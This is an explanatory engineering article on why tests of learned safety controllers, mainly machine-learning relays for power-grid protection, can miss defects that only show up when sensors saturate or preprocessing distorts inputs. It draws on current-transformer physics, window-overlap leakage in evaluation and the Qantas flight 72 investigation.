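# Testing safety-critical learned controllers on inputs distorted by sensors and preprocessing

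## What happens to a signal before a learned controller sees it?

A learned controller is a decision rule that engineers fit to data rather than write out as a formula, and its output triggers or steers a physical action. Some brake cars, while others dose drugs or, in research studies, order a circuit breaker to open. The controller's input is a number that a sensor, electronics and software have derived from a physical quantity, and any of them may have altered it on the way. Testing such a controller is therefore largely a matter of choosing what inputs to give it. Simulations and clean recordings are cheap and plentiful, but they often leave out the errors that sensors and preprocessing add in service, and those errors can be at their worst during the sudden events that a safety controller exists to handle.

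The measurement chain is everything between the physical quantity and the controller's input: the sensor, the filters, the sampling, the window of recent samples, the scaling and any features that software computes. An input from a simulation or recording is clean if it lacks the chain's errors, and an input is distorted if the chain has changed its relation to the physical quantity. "Clean" describes only the measurement, so even a severe simulated short circuit gives a clean input if the simulation leaves out the sensor.

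The electrical grid offers a well-understood example. When lightning or a fallen tree connects a live conductor to earth or to another conductor, the current in the line can rise to many times its normal value within milliseconds. Engineers call this a fault. A protective relay measures the line's current and voltage and, when it detects a fault on its own stretch of line, orders a circuit breaker to disconnect it. The relay is a protective function, meaning a controller that detects a dangerous condition and acts on it. According to *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), it must decide within milliseconds. Conventional relays apply fixed formulas and thresholds. Researchers have proposed learned models for part of the work and have tested them mostly on simulated data. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*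 (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) reports that, in an earlier review of 119 studies, only 16% used real-world data and 52.1% did not state the sampling frequency, without which nobody can reconstruct a study's measurement chain.

Protection engineers split a relay's reliability into dependability, which means acting whenever action is needed, and security, which means not acting otherwise. Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity. Electropedia's *reliability of protection* (1995), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers both parts. A more sensitive setting improves dependability but reduces security, because it catches more faults but also trips unnecessarily more often. Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995) defines security as a probability "under given conditions for a given time interval". A relay's security figure therefore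 applies only to the stated conditions, and a test on clean inputs covers a narrow set of them. An unnecessary trip, or nuisance trip, can also happen during a real fault. Electropedia's *unwanted operation of protection* (1995) includes tripping for a fault that another device should have cleared.

### One fault current, stage by stage

For example, a 50 Hz power line, on which one cycle lasts 20 ms, might carry 2,000 A until a fault raises the current to 10,000 A. A relay's electronics cannot handle such currents, so the line passes through a current transformer, an iron ring with a winding around it that delivers a scaled-down copy of the current. With a ratio of 2000:5, the copy is 5 A before the fault and should be 25 A after it. The actual value after the fault depends on the iron, and the error can be far more than a few per cent.

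Wires carry the copy to the relay. *Beyond the Knee Point* (Hargrave, Thompson and Heilman, 2017) describes what a modern digital relay does with it. An internal transformer steps the current down to milliamperes, a small resistor turns that into millivolts, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the millivolts into samples. Before the converter, a low-pass filter called an anti-aliasing filter removes frequencies too high for the sampling rate. Without it, a component at 950 Hz sampled 1,000 times a second would be indistinguishable from one at 50 Hz, and the relay would measure mains current that does not exist. The filter also adds a short delay and somewhat rounds sharp edges, including edges that would have revealed a fault in the sensor.

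The converter clips whatever exceeds its range, adds a little noise by rounding everything else to finite steps, and records nothing between samples. Hargrave and colleagues show a case where a current transformer error lasting a quarter of a cycle caused a conventional relay to trip wrongly. An engineer reading the record at four samples per cycle could easily have missed the error.

A learned model usually receives a window, the most recent stretch of samples. Oelhaf and colleagues use data sampled at 6,400 Hz and give their models 20 ms windows that advance in steps of 5 ms. Each window holds 128 samples per channel, so with three voltages and three currents from each of eight relay positions, the input contains 6,144 numbers. The step adds a delay of up to 5 ms, because a fault that begins just after one window closes does not appear in the input until the next. In their reference data,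 all measurements are synchronised, noise-free and always available, with no errors from current and voltage transformers. They cut the recordings around the true time of the fault, which they take from the simulation and which, they note, a relay in service would not have.

Some designs pass the raw samples to the controller. Others first compute features. The most common feature in protection is the phasor, which is the amplitude and phase of the mains-frequency part of the signal, usually taken over one full cycle. This calculation is meant to discard nearly everything that is not at 50 Hz, but it also discards most of the evidence that a sensor is distorting the signal. Hargrave and colleagues compare the raw and filtered records of the same event and find that the saturated waveform, with chunks missing from every cycle, looks like ordinary fault current after the relay filters it. The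 filtered current is too small and its phase angle is too far ahead, but both values are plausible for some other fault.

The designer typically scales the inputs next, subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread so that they all have a similar range. Oelhaf and colleagues require designers to fit these constants on the training data alone and keep them fixed, a sound practice that stops information about the test set from leaking into the model. If the training data are clean, though, the constants are calculated from currents that no transformer has shrunk. Another method divides each window by its own largest sample. Wada, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-guided Variable Projection for Phasor and Fault-Time Estimation Under DDC Offset*, do this before a neural network (the "transformer" in their title is a type of network, not the iron-cored device) and recover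 the true size later from the original samples. A design without that last step could not distinguish a small current from a large one of the same shape.

The learned model then computes its output, and extra logic may wait for several agreeing outputs before it sends the trip command. Oelhaf and colleagues warn that a short window does not imply a short total delay, because processing and inference also take time.

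### How a current transformer saturates

The iron core is the stage with the most physics in it. The winding around the core has to produce a voltage, because something must push the copied current through the wires and the relay. Engineers call that connected load the burden. By the law of induction the voltage $v$ equals the number of turns $N$ times the rate of change of the magnetic flux $\phi$ in the core. Turned round, the flux is the accumulated voltage:

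$$\phi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^t v\,dt$$

With a fixed resistive burden, a current transformer's secondary voltage is proportional to its secondary current, so the flux in the core follows the area under the current curve. A steady sine wave adds area in one half-cycle and subtracts the same area in the next, so the flux swings between two fixed limits. The output remains an accurate copy of the input current as long as the iron core can carry the peak flux.

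The iron core can carry only a limited amount of flux, however. When the flux reaches that limit it stops changing, the voltage collapses, and the copied current falls towards zero while the full fault current is still flowing in the line. This is called saturation. The copy recovers when the line current reverses and starts to draw the flux back down. Hargrave and colleagues describe saturation with an equivalent circuit in which part of the copied current flows through a branch that represents the core. In normal operation the branch has an impedance of 6,000 ohms, alongside a burden of 4 ohms, and takes 0.01 A out of 15.01 A. On the saturated part of the same curve its impedance drops to 49.6 ohms and it takes 10 A out of 134 A. These figures are averages over whole cycles, and within a cycle the copied current can be lost entirely for several milliseconds.

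A large current can saturate a core on its own, but an asymmetric current is the more common danger. The current in an inductive circuit cannot change instantly. If the new sine wave would start at a different value from the current already flowing when the fault begins, a direct-current component, called the decaying direct-current offset, makes up the difference and then decays. Its starting size depends on the point in the voltage cycle at which the fault begins. Its decay depends on X/R, the ratio of reactance to resistance in the circuit that feeds the fault, through the time constant $\tau = (X/R)/\omega$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the mains frequency. While the offset lasts, the current spends much more time on one side of zero than on the other, and the area it adds in one half-cycle is not fully cancelled in the next.

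Chowdhury, Finney and colleagues (2019), in *Determining CT Requirements for Generator and Transformer Protective Relays*, give equations for the current and the resulting flux. For a fully offset fault current they reduce to

$$i(t) = I\left(e^{-t/\tau} - \cos\omega t\right), \qquad \phi(t) = \frac{X}{R}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right) - \sin\omega t$$

with the flux in units of the peak that a steady symmetrical current of the same size would produce. The symmetrical current needs 1 unit. The offset current needs up to 1 + X/R, so with X/R at 15 the core must carry sixteen times as much flux for a fault of the same size.

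For a given current, the voltage a current transformer must supply is proportional to its burden, which increases with the length of the wire. Hargrave and colleagues describe a generator with two sets of current transformers that had identical ratings, one connected by 15-foot wires with a burden of 0.17 ohms and the other by 300-foot wires with a burden of 2.44 ohms. When a newly energised power transformer drew a surge of magnetising current through both sets, the set with the long wires saturated. A conventional relay that trips on any difference between the two readings then disconnected the generator, although it was healthy.

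Residual magnetism, or remanence, is harder to plan for. If a breaker opens while the core is strongly magnetised, some of the flux can stay in the core until the next fault. The core then has less capacity than usual if the new fault drives flux in the same direction, and more if it drives flux in the opposite direction. Hargrave and colleagues cite a survey of 141 current transformers on a 230 kV system in which 43% held more than 40% remanence. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the upper range in the same survey was 61 to 80%.

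How much remanence matters depends on how fast the controller acts. Hargrave and colleagues argue that saturation from remanence lasts only about half a cycle and does little harm to standard relay algorithms. Chowdhury and colleagues agree for slower functions but argue that those acting in less than a cycle generally have to account for remanence. Neither position clearly covers a learned detector with a 20 ms window, because at 50 Hz half a cycle of missing current fills half of its input.

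### The usual criterion, and what a steady test leaves out

Benmouyal, Roberts and Zocholl (1996), in *Selecting CTs to Optimize Relay Performance*, reduce the physics to one inequality, which protection engineers still use:

$$\left(\frac{X}{R} + 1\right) \times I_f \times Z_b \le 20$$

Here $I_f$ is the largest fault current as a multiple of the transformer's rated current, $Z_b$ is the burden as a multiple of the standard burden for its class, and X/R is that of the line-side circuit. The 20 comes from the American rating system, which requires a transformer to deliver 20 times its rated current into its standard burden with an error of no more than 10%. The rating assumes a steady, symmetrical sine wave, so the factor X/R + 1 accounts for the extra demand of a fully offset one. Hargrave and colleagues use a more exact version that adds the resistance of the transformer's own winding to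 both the actual and the standard burden.

For the fault above, $I_f$ is 5. Let X/R be 15 and the burden half the standard value. With full offset, the left-hand side is 16 × 5 × 0.5 = 40, twice the limit. Without offset, it is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, an eighth of the limit. An engineer who tests this transformer with a steady 10,000 A will see an accurate copy of the current at the output, because the test current has the right size but lacks the offset that would saturate the core.

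Even that steady test is rarely done at high currents. Hargrave and colleagues explain that currents near 20 times the rating are difficult to generate, so testers apply a voltage to the secondary winding and measure how much current the core draws. This shows the core's capacity but not what the relay would receive during a fault.

The criterion is a worst-case bound. Hargrave and colleagues stress that a value over 20 means the transformer could saturate, not that it will. Most faults are less severe than the worst case, because insulation tends to fail near the peak of the voltage, when the offset is small. Chowdhury and colleagues cite 95% of faults as occurring within 40 degrees of the voltage maximum. Benmouyal and colleagues note that three-phase faults are an exception, because the three currents cannot all be at zero together, so at least one phase has an offset. A test set drawn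 at random from ordinary faults will therefore contain few severe cases, and a large share of those will be three-phase faults.

Engineers cannot always prevent saturation by buying a larger current transformer. For a transformer with a 3000:5 ratio and a burden of 2.5 ohms, Benmouyal and colleagues calculate a permissible fault current of 40,547 A when X/R is 3.7, but only 6,478 A when it is 28.6. They consider it impractical to avoid saturation near generators, where both X/R and the fault current are high. Hargrave and colleagues report that fault currents in the cramped switchgear of lower-voltage installations can exceed 200 times the transformer's rating.

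GE Grid Solutions describes a common compromise, which is to require only that the transformer stay out of saturation until the relay has operated. Chowdhury and colleagues give a formula for the time available. In the worked example, the core can carry 8 times the flux of the symmetrical current and the time constant is 48 ms, which gives about 30 ms if the core starts without remanence. A conventional one-cycle relay can operate within that time. A learned detector uses all of it if it waits for a full 20 ms of fault data, loses up to 5 ms to the step between windows and then requires a second agreeing window. Remanence shortens the available time sharply. If the core already holds 60% of its maximum flux in the wrong direction, the same flux equation predicts saturation at roughly 10 ms, before the detector has a full window of fault data.

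Benmouyal and colleagues examined how a conventional digital relay responded to a severe three-phase fault of 33,195 A on a 230 kV line, 1.55 miles from a generating station, with an X/R ratio of 25. By their criterion, the current transformer could saturate from 7,413 A. For the first cycle, the measured phasor on the worst phase stayed within about 3% of the true value. Half a cycle later, it had fallen to 58.3% of the true current and led it by 23.7 degrees. At two cycles, it was at 35%, with a lead of 54 degrees. The relay still tripped promptly because it had reached its decision before the core saturated, but it later labelled the three-phase fault as a fault between two phases and earth. In a second run, with the offset on the other two phases, it placed the fault at more than twice its true distance. Saturation therefore need not stop a fast enough relay from tripping, but a learned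 model that classifies or locates faults from later windows would be working on the corrupted part of the record.

### The lag of a one-cycle phasor

Even a perfect current transformer leaves a distortion that the software creates by itself. To compute a phasor, a relay takes the last $N$ samples, one full cycle of them, and compares them with a reference cosine and sine:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-j2\pi n/N}$$

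For a steady 50 Hz current, the calculated phasor is correct. For 20 ms after a fault suddenly changes the current, the window contains samples from both before and after the change. Suppose the current steps from 2,000 A to 10,000 A with no offset and no change of phase. Ten milliseconds later, half the samples in the window are from before the step, and the phasor gives 6,000 A, a magnitude the line current never had. The calculated current crosses a relay threshold of 8,000 A about 15 ms after the fault began. When the breaker opens, the calculated current likewise takes a full cycle to fall to zero.

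The offset makes matters worse. The formula assumes that the waveform repeats every cycle, but a decaying component does not, so part of it leaks into the 50 Hz result. In simulations of a 60 Hz system, whose cycle lasts 16.7 ms, Wada and colleagues found that the standard calculation overshot the true amplitude by 10 to 14% on average and took about 20 to 25 ms to settle within 5% of it. Their own estimator settled in about 12.5 ms. It does so by holding the pre-fault value until 150 samples of fault data have arrived, so during that wait its output also describes the line as it was before the fault.

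An overshoot of this size changes the decision of some relays. A distance relay divides the voltage phasor by the current phasor to estimate the impedance, and so the distance, to the fault. It should trip at once only for faults within a set portion of the line, called Zone 1. If the current reads too high, the fault appears too close. *An Accurate Modulation-Assisted Method for Phasor Estimation Under Decaying DC Offsets* (2026) tests this with a fault at 85% of the line's length, just outside Zone 1. Errors in the current phasor shifted the calculated impedance during the first moments of the fault. Such errors can make a relay trip for a fault that another relay should clear.

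A learned model that takes raw samples avoids the averaging but still has to wait for data. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty of detecting a fault at its onset to the first window, which may contain only part of the fault's signature. The false trips in that study clustered just after the fault had cleared, which is consistent with leftover transients. The study did not include sensor errors or current transformer saturation, so these difficulties came from timing alone. Any further smoothing, such as a median filter to remove spikes, adds more delay.

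### Other sensors, and six kinds of distortion

Engineers can calculate the grid's distortions unusually exactly, but other sensors also perform worst at bad moments. A car's camera sets its exposure from frames it has already taken, so the first frames after a tunnel can come out white. Video compression discards fine detail to save data, and tends to discard more when much of the picture changes at once. An aircraft derives its airspeed from pressure in a small forward-facing tube, which ice can block in the weather where the crew most needs the reading. A continuous glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which trails blood glucose by several minutes. The gap between the two hardly matters while blood glucose is steady, but it is widest when blood glucose is falling fast and an insulin pump should stop.

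| Class | In grid protection | In other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rounding and electronic noise on each sample | Grain in a camera image at night |
| Bias | A transformer ratio that is slightly off | A glucose sensor that has drifted since calibration |
| Delay | The one-cycle phasor; the anti-aliasing filter | Glucose under the skin trailing the blood |
| Loss | A missing channel or a dropped data packet | A dropped video frame |
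| Clipping | A converter at the end of its range | White pixels in low sun |
| Event-dependent distortion | Current transformer saturation; leakage of the offset into the phasor | Compression that worsens with motion; icing of an airspeed probe |

A tester can add noise, a fixed bias or a fixed delay to any recording without knowing what it shows, and can apply clipping using only the signal's present value. Event-dependent distortion requires more information. For example, to compute the output of a saturated transformer, the tester must know X/R, the burden, the point in the voltage cycle at which the fault began and the flux that the last fault left in the core. The last two change from one fault to the next. Distortions also combine in service, because a saturated current passes through the same filter, converter and phasor calculation as any other current and picks up their delays and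 noise. Oelhaf and colleagues go beyond clean data, but they test additive noise, timing jitter and a simplified model of saturation as separate conditions.

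## Why can a defective controller pass a test on clean inputs?

A latent defect is a flaw in a controller that stays hidden until a particular input pattern occurs. For example, a learned detector might recognise faults by the shape of the current waveform but miss them when saturation in the current transformer cuts out parts of that waveform. If the test simulation leaves out the current transformer, the waveforms never have these gaps, and the detector scores perfectly however many faults the tester simulates.

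### What 10,000 tests without a failure prove

Suppose the tester runs 10,000 independent clean faults and the detector catches all of them. If its failure rate on such inputs is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

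Now suppose, for illustration, that 2% of real faults saturate the sensor and that the detector misses 30% of those. Even if it never fails on a clean input, its failure rate in service would be 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, twenty times the bound.

There is no statistical error here. The bound is valid for faults like those in the test, where no sensor saturates. The rate in service is an average over a different mix of faults. With $s$ for the share of faults that saturate the sensor, it is

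$$p_{\text{service}} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{clean}} + s\,p_{\text{saturated}}$$

The clean test bounds only $p_{\text{clean}}$. A million clean tests without a failure would lower that bound to 0.0003% but would not change the second term. If engineers know from service records that $s$ is 2% but know nothing about $p_{\text{saturated}}$, they have to allow for a detector that fails on every saturated fault, so they can claim only that the overall failure rate is below about 2.03%.

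The choice of inputs matters much more than their number. With the same invented figures, testing about 500 faults sampled as they occur in service would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and testing nine deliberately saturated inputs would give about the same chance.

### Overlapping windows

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but learned detectors usually work on overlapping windows. The benchmark that Oelhaf and colleagues use contains 9,022 simulated faults. With 160 ms of signal kept around each fault, their 20 ms windows and 5 ms steps give 29 windows per fault, so 10,000 windows come from only about 345 faults. If the windows from one fault tend to pass or fail together, the number of independent tests is closer to 345 than to 10,000, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.9%.

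Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how much evidence overlapping test windows add when comparing two classifiers that recognise activities such as walking from phones and body-worn sensors. Increasing the overlap from zero to 75%, the level used in the grid benchmark, nearly quadrupled the number of windows. The information in them, judged by how much the uncertainty of the comparison shrank, grew by a factor of only 1.75 to 1.94. The exact factor depends on the data, so they advise against a standard correction such as dividing the number of windows by four.

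Overlap between windows distorts test results more when the tester shuffles the windows before dividing them into training and test sets. Two windows of $L$ samples that start $s$ samples apart share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their samples. After shuffling, most test windows have close neighbours from the same event in the training set, so a model can score well by memorising those neighbours without learning anything that applies to new events, a problem known as leakage. Oelhaf and colleagues prevent it by keeping all windows from one simulated fault on the same side of the split. For long continuous recordings, *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proposes cutting the raw signal into separate chunks, assigning each chunk to training or testing, and only then forming windows.

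Splitting near-identical rows at random between training and test data can make a nearly useless model look impressive. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, used a public dataset from a laboratory grid with relays and phasor measurements. Their models detected cyberattacks rather than faults, but the data also had many near-identical rows per event. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections for each class and averages the results across classes. A perfect score is 1. Their strongest model scored 0.905 when they split the rows at random and 0.594 when they held out whole files. Random guessing scores about 0.50.

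Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to locate a smartphone in a disused mine from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. With windows of 700 samples and a step of one sample, neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their content. Across 112 model configurations, the median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data and 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was also new. Leakage between overlapping windows does not account for the whole drop, because an unfamiliar phone or person also makes the task harder. In a more direct comparison, raising the step from 2 to 100 samples lowered precision on the random split by a median of 0.256, although the longer step also left fewer windows to train on.

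Careless data splitting is widespread in at least one neighbouring field, the diagnosis of worn machine bearings. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) cites earlier work that found data-splitting problems in over 90% of published papers.

### Simplifications that training and test data share

A train/test split without leakage can still hide a defect if both halves share the same simplification. Because Oelhaf and colleagues position their windows relative to the true start of the fault, a fault that begins inside a window always begins 5, 10 or 15 ms after the window opens, in both the training and test data. In service, it could begin at any point. A model that depended on those three positions would score no worse on the test. A test set built the same way as the training set could not reveal this flaw, though their models may well not have it.

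The mine experiment shows a hidden dependence on phone orientation. Platte and colleagues gave some networks the phone's orientation as well as the magnetic field. In one of their two mines, this raised median precision by 0.010 on the random split but lowered it by 0.202 on a phone that had supplied no training data. A plausible reason is that orientation helps to identify a particular recording, which is useful only if the test windows come from the same recording.

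A shared simplification can also lead a designer to choose the wrong model. Platte and colleagues ranked 96 configurations by their random-split scores and found almost no correlation (−0.05) with the ranking on a new phone. The rankings on a new phone and on a new person had a correlation of 0.82. The random split produced the highest scores but did not help identify the configuration that would transfer best.

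### Preprocessing that changes between training and service

The deployed measurement chain may also differ from the one that produced the training data. For example, an engineer might train a model on windows of 128 samples taken at 6,400 Hz, which is exactly one cycle at 50 Hz, and install it in a relay that samples at 4,800 Hz. A cycle now has 96 samples, so the 128-sample window covers one and a third cycles. The model receives no separate timing information, so a healthy 50 Hz current produces the same input that a 67 Hz current would have produced in training. Software can convert the signal to 6,400 Hz by interpolation, but it cannot restore components above 2,400 Hz, which the slower sampling never captured. A test on the original 6,400 Hz data would reveal neither problem.

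*SysNoise* (2023) reports how accuracy changed when image models were trained with one set of software routines and tested with others, with their weights unchanged. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, identified 76.57% of test images correctly with the resizing routine used in training, but 72.09% with a cruder routine from another software library. Even switching to the other library's version of nominally the same method, bilinear interpolation, lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. A much smaller network, designed for microcontrollers, lost up to 9.31 points from changes in resizing alone.

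These losses are hard to predict from one task or one change to the next. Switching to a different image decoder lowered ResNet-50's classification accuracy by about one percentage point but barely affected models that locate objects in a scene. Storing ResNet-50's numbers in 8 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.06 points when this was the only change and by 1.09 points when added to other mismatches, so a tester who checked each change separately would have dismissed its effect as negligible. The images were ordinary photographs and no model controlled anything, so the percentages do not translate directly into missed braking decisions.

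In measurement tasks, a preprocessing error can produce a consistent bias as well as a lower score. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports on models that measure a fetus's head from ultrasound images. These models don't control a device, but clinicians use such measurements to judge growth. On the same images from a handheld probe, the mean error was 16.59 mm when the software preserved the image's proportions and 49.45 mm when it squeezed the image into the model's input shape. Squeezing made the measurements too small in every case. Even with correct resizing, the models were not fit for the handheld probe, because the best preprocessing still left a 6.9-fold gap in error between the devices.

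### Stages that the test skips

Tests often miss preprocessing errors because the tester feeds prepared inputs straight to the model. *ML-EXray* (2021), a study of models on phones and similar devices, lists typical mistakes in the code between camera and model: the wrong resizing routine, a rotated image, brightness values scaled from 0 to 1 when the model expects −1 to 1, or colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. The wrong colour order alone reduced accuracy by 7 to 19%. Even if the product had any of these defects, the model would pass a test on images from the training pipeline, because that pipeline already delivers them in the right form.

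A test can also skip another part of the decision. Oelhaf and colleagues take the fault time as given, so they test only how well a model classifies a fault that something else has already detected. A deployed version would need its own detection stage or trigger. If that trigger reacted slightly late, it could select a window that opens 1 ms after the fault began. Under the benchmark's labelling rules, the correct answer for that window is that no fault started in it. A classifier with a perfect test score would give that answer, and the relay would fail to trip.

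Engineers can include more of the chain with a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the physical device to a simulated grid. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* covers 19 studies on locating faults in transmission grids, only one of which included such a test. According to the review, the method has the same limits as the simulation that drives it and becomes far more informative when engineers play back recordings of real faults.

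### How common clean testing is in grid research

Only 16% of the 119 studies in the same review, all published from 2020 to 2024, used real-world data. About half omitted the sampling frequency, 34.5% did not state the voltage level, 82.5% gave no access to their data, and only two studies released their code or models. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun most of these detectors on distorted inputs.

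The review describes many current datasets as "too clean" because they often leave out background noise, switching operations and disturbances that affect all conductors together. Many studies report nearly perfect accuracy, but most evaluations assume measurements without noise, gaps or delay. Few studies have examined missing data. These findings apply to published research, not to commercial relays, which manufacturers must put through standard tests before sale.

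Real recordings help, but there are seldom enough of them. One study in the review used fewer than 200 real events. With the invented figures above, a sample of 200 faults would contain about four with a saturated sensor, and the defective detector would have a 30% chance of passing all 200. Utilities also struggle to collect good recordings. According to the review, buffers overflow and communication links fail during faults, so data can be incomplete for the most severe events.

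### What clean tests are good for

Clean tests are still necessary. In a simulation, the tester knows exactly when the fault began, where it was and which conductors it involved. An expert may have to label a field recording, and even then it may remain ambiguous. Another laboratory can also repeat a clean test on identical inputs. If a new version of the software fails a case that the old version passed, the software must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

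Testing on clean inputs also separates errors of logic from errors of measurement. Oelhaf and colleagues tried a simple linear model on their clean data, and it scored a macro-F1 of 0.095 at naming the type of fault. A program that always answered "no new fault" would score about 0.09, so the model can be rejected without simulating a saturated transformer. Their best learned model for locating faults was wrong by 10.2% of the line's length on average, or about 10 km on a 100 km line. Because the measurements were perfect, this error came from the model or the information available to it, and a better sensor would not have helped.

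A clean result is also the baseline for tests with distortion. Because Oelhaf and colleagues add each measurement error separately, and only to the held-out faults, any change from the clean score comes from that error. Without that baseline, a tester could see that a detector had missed a fault but not whether it would have caught the fault with a perfect sensor.

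## Have such defects escaped testing in real systems?

Defects of this kind have passed extensive testing and reached service in airliners and solar power plants. The best-documented cases are a Qantas flight in 2008 and two mass shutdowns of Californian solar plants in 2016 and 2017. They show how testing can miss a defect, but they involve conventional software, so they don't show how often learned controllers fail. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator was still investigating a case closer to learned control, Tesla's driver-assistance software.

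### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising in smooth air at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

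The aircraft's flight control computers had commanded the pitch-down to prevent a stall that was not happening. An aircraft stalls, losing lift, when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The A330 measures this angle of attack with three sensors, and its computers lower the nose if the angle becomes too large. Protection engineers call such an unneeded action a loss of security.

Two minutes earlier, one of the three units that process the sensor signals had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, for angle of attack and many other quantities, and it marked the false angles as valid. The unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, but the ATSB could not establish the trigger. Nothing sudden was happening outside the aircraft, so this was not an event-dependent distortion like that from a saturated current transformer. The defect depended on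 the timing of the spikes.

The computers checked the three angles 25 times a second. For most quantities they used the middle of the three values, which one faulty unit cannot pull far from the truth. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two right-hand sensors can both be wrong and outvote the left one. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

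- The computer limited how fast the average could change.
- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computer ignored both and held the last valid angle for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

These rules work for a lasting error. The computer holds the old angle, rejects the faulty unit after one second and, at 1.2 seconds, resumes with the average of the two remaining sensors. The rules also work for a single spike, which ends before the hold does, and for any further spikes that start and end during the hold.

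The weakness was in the step that ended the hold. For one sample, the computer accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the middle value and without limiting its rate of change. If a second spike was present at that instant, it passed straight through. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down by simulation:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle the computer used |
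|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | Correct | 2.3° |
| 0 s | False | 2.3°, held |
| Within 1 s | Correct again, so the unit stays in use | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, a second spike | 26°, the average of 50.6° and sensor 2's 2.3° |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 s | Correct again | Falling gradually from 26° |

Because the rate limit applied to the return from 26° but not to the jump up to it, the computer kept using a false angle after the spike had ended. Two protections responded, one adding 4° of nose-down elevator and the other 6°, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. Airbus needed a pattern of at least four spikes and two holds to reproduce it.

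### Why Airbus's tests missed the defect

Airbus added the hold because of a problem found in an earlier test. It had first used the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no hold. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together and the computers rejected the sensor that was correct. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and set 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could use an old angle during dynamic manoeuvres, so it required the computer to take a fresh reading before starting another hold. ATSB concludes that this redesign unintentionally introduced the weakness.

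Airbus engineers could test the new version by injecting values into a simulation of the complete flight control system before anyone built the hardware. Later they used test benches, a ground rig with the aircraft's real systems, and instrumented flights that recorded more than 10,000 parameters. After the redesign, they tested the situation that had prompted it and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered faults in a single unit, including spikes, and concluded that the algorithm could withstand them all. A test with one spike of any size would have supported that conclusion.

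The safety analysis had correctly identified the danger that a false high angle could lead to a nose-down command the crew could not counteract, and it rated this effect as hazardous. However, the analysts found only one scenario, in which two units sent false angles at the same time, and they calculated its probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among its possible faults. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had very few.

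The ATSB believes that systematically checking all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the change from one mode to another, could probably have found the defect. Searching over the spacing of spikes would be one such check. The ATSB accepts that systematic checking would be a large task for a whole flight control system, but considers it more justifiable for a small change or a safety-critical function. Nearly 20 years later, it could not determine how much of this checking Airbus had done.

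ATSB is less hopeful about two other remedies. A written requirement that the algorithm withstand every failure of a single unit would not necessarily have led to more testing, because the designers already believed the algorithm met it. Automated safety analysis would probably have missed the defect, since it mostly starts from known and fairly simple equipment faults.

### Twenty-eight million flight hours

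The defect had not shown up in service either. A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and flight 72 was the only known case in which false angles from one unit led to a nose-down command. The ATSB puts the rate at less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is within the range that the certification guidance recommends for a hazardous effect. The ATSB also considers it very unlikely that the defect could have destroyed the aircraft, partly because the two protections are unavailable or slower to act near the ground.

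The rate is so low mainly because units hardly ever send repeated spikes. ATSB knows of only three occasions, including flight 72, in 128 million hours of the units' operation. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft as flight 72 caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. In December 2008, the crew of another A330 followed a procedure introduced after flight 72 and switched off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds. One of the three occasions therefore ended in an upset. Three are too few to estimate how often repeated spikes lead to an upset, but they are much better evidence about the defect than the millions of hours in which the algorithm received no repeated spikes.

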